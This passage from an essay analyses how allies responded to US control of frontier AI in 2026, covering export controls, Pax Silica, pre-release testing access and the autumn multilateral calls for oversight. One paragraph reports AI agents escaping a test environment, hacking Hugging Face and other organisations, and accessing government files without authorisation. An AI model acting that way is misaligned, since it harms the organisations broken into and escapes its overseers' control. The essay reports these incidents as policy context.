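The same administration was trying to get other countries to use American AI. Its 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to spread American systems, hardware and standards around the world, and a government program promotes exports of the "full AI technology stack", from chips to software. These exports could greatly benefit buyers, but they are sales, not the sharing of benefits that MacAskill or Aschenbrenner have in mind. Kerry thinks the government undermined its own program by showing customers that it could cut them off.

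The other offer was Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. Kerry counts 24 governments in it. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in India that the United States wanted to help its partners achieve "strategic autonomy".

According to Axios, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in the last full week of June, while the ban still kept their citizens from using Fable 5. They agreed to closer cooperation with the United States just after hearing about a "kill switch" that it had used. This is the most useful fact in the episode for defenders of the American role, because governments that thought American leadership illegitimate could at least have delayed joining.

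They had good reasons to sign that have little to do with legitimacy. Europe needs minerals and chips whoever makes the best models, and a member of the partnership is more likely to be heard than an outsider. The two offers also cover different things. Neither Kerry nor Axios describes Pax Silica or the export program as guaranteeing that a partner will keep its access to frontier models or be warned before losing it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his government would like trusted partners to help set the controls on such technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was asking for a part in how decisions are made, which Schmidt would call throughput, but not for a veto.

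Meanwhile, the EU kept asking for access to Mythos. On 1 July a spokesman said the Commission hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing, and that in the meantime it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI. This gave Europe a second supplier, but OpenAI is also subject to the US government, which had just asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

### Protection from American AI

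Premise 2 promises security as well as wealth, and in 2026 some of the danger came from American systems. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own. In July OpenAI had admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own models hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

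Australians had no vote on how OpenAI tests its agents, no American agency had promised to protect their files, and they had to rely on someone telling them. Under the commitments that ended the June block, the US government gets information first. Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to it, share new safeguards with it, and let it see threat reports before publication. The company hoped this could become a template for cooperation between countries, but the commitments include nothing comparable for the Australian government. A foreign government could write a similar duty to share information into its own law and enforce it against any company that wanted to sell there.

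Independent testing would help foreigners find problems in advance, but their access to models for testing got worse over the summer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only, and for the first time the British institute did not get to test a new Anthropic model before release. Minval reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that month.

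Later that month a British official confirmed that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the institute until American reviewers had seen them. The request came from the office of the National Cyber Director. According to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, the reasoning was that reviewers should first make sure American systems were safe, and that allies should get the models afterwards. It is normal for a government to want this, and if the American review takes a week, the delay may do no harm. But it also means that Americans are protected before allies are. In terms of Buchanan and Keohane's used-car example, the buyer may bring a mechanic only after the dealer's own mechanic has finished.

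### Statements in the autumn

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint call for control of frontier AI. Twenty countries and the EU backed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, though some reports count 22 leaders. The signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, which would have helped Australia. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when AI systems crossed agreed thresholds.

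Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that none of this is binding, and the signatories left the thresholds to later negotiations. The United States and China did not sign, and according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. Burnham had his own plan, in which Britain would act as an "honest broker" and its institute would take a leading role. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

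Eight days after the joint call, the White House and six American companies signed their voluntary accord on AI safety, which gives foreign governments no role. Washington was more willing to talk to China about AI than to let its allies constrain it. American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns in the same week as the joint call.

The newest of these texts dates from November. The French, Canadian and Dutch governments published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It calls for advanced AI that is "widely available to all" and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Taken literally, this rejects the benevolent-hegemon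 defense, but governments agree to such statements easily, and the text does not commit anyone to giving up American models.

In July 2025 China's government made a rival offer, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It presented the organization as a way to include developing countries. The September signatories looked to the United Nations instead. In practice, China's more tempting offer may be its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web noted that one of them, Kimi K2.7, stayed freely available throughout the June block. Defenders of US control usually describe the Chinese alternative as AI in the hands of a one-party state, and they would be right to worry about an AGI that nobody else could copy. But a Nairobi company running Kimi on its own machines has a model that neither Beijing nor Washington can switch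 off. The company would still depend on Beijing for the next version, and it would have no assurance that the model's safeguards were adequate.

### Acceptance, dependence or hedging

No leader who spoke in June seems to have denied that the United States may control what American companies export. Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong. If Britain did ask for an exemption, it was treating Washington as entitled to refuse. Even the Commission objected to discrimination between partners, not to American controls themselves. Allies control their own exports of weapons and machine tools, and would not want to give up that right. This was a kind of acceptance, but of something much more modest than US-controlled AGI. A Canadian can agree that Washington may stop the sale of a new model without agreeing that it may run a system Canadian hospitals cannot do without.

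Dependence explains the British case best, but it explains much less about Canada and the EU, which used American models and joined American partnerships while complaining in public and paying for alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, described governments as joining Pax Silica, using American technology where they could, and planning to "build around what we can't". Cohere sells a possible alternative, so he is not neutral, but his description fits. Europe similarly built Galileo while continuing to use GPS.

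Some invented numbers show why a government might be angry about the block and still renew its subscriptions. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a country, and the best model it could run itself is worth 80. If the American model is unavailable for 19 days in a year, the country loses about 5. Switching permanently to its own model would lose it 20 every year, so switching makes sense only if the Americans are likely to cut it off for more than 73 days a year. Keeping its own model in reserve would recover about 4 of the 5. That is worth doing if the reserve costs less than 4 a year, and perhaps even if it costs more, because a government with a reserve is harder to threaten. If Washington timed a cut-off for the middle of a trade dispute, the country could lose far more than the value of 19 days of service.

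The reserve is worth less if the gap between the models grows. If the country's own model were worth only 20, the reserve would recover about 1 of the 5, and few governments would pay much for it. A decisive American lead in AGI would create this situation. Hedging was affordable in 2026 because the second-best models were only months behind.

Mainly rich countries could afford to build a national model. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, but neither has an obvious way to pay for one, and most poor countries made no statement that reached the international press. They may be content with American AI, or they may have concluded that complaining would get them nothing. They would keep using the models in either case, so their continued use doesn't show which is true.
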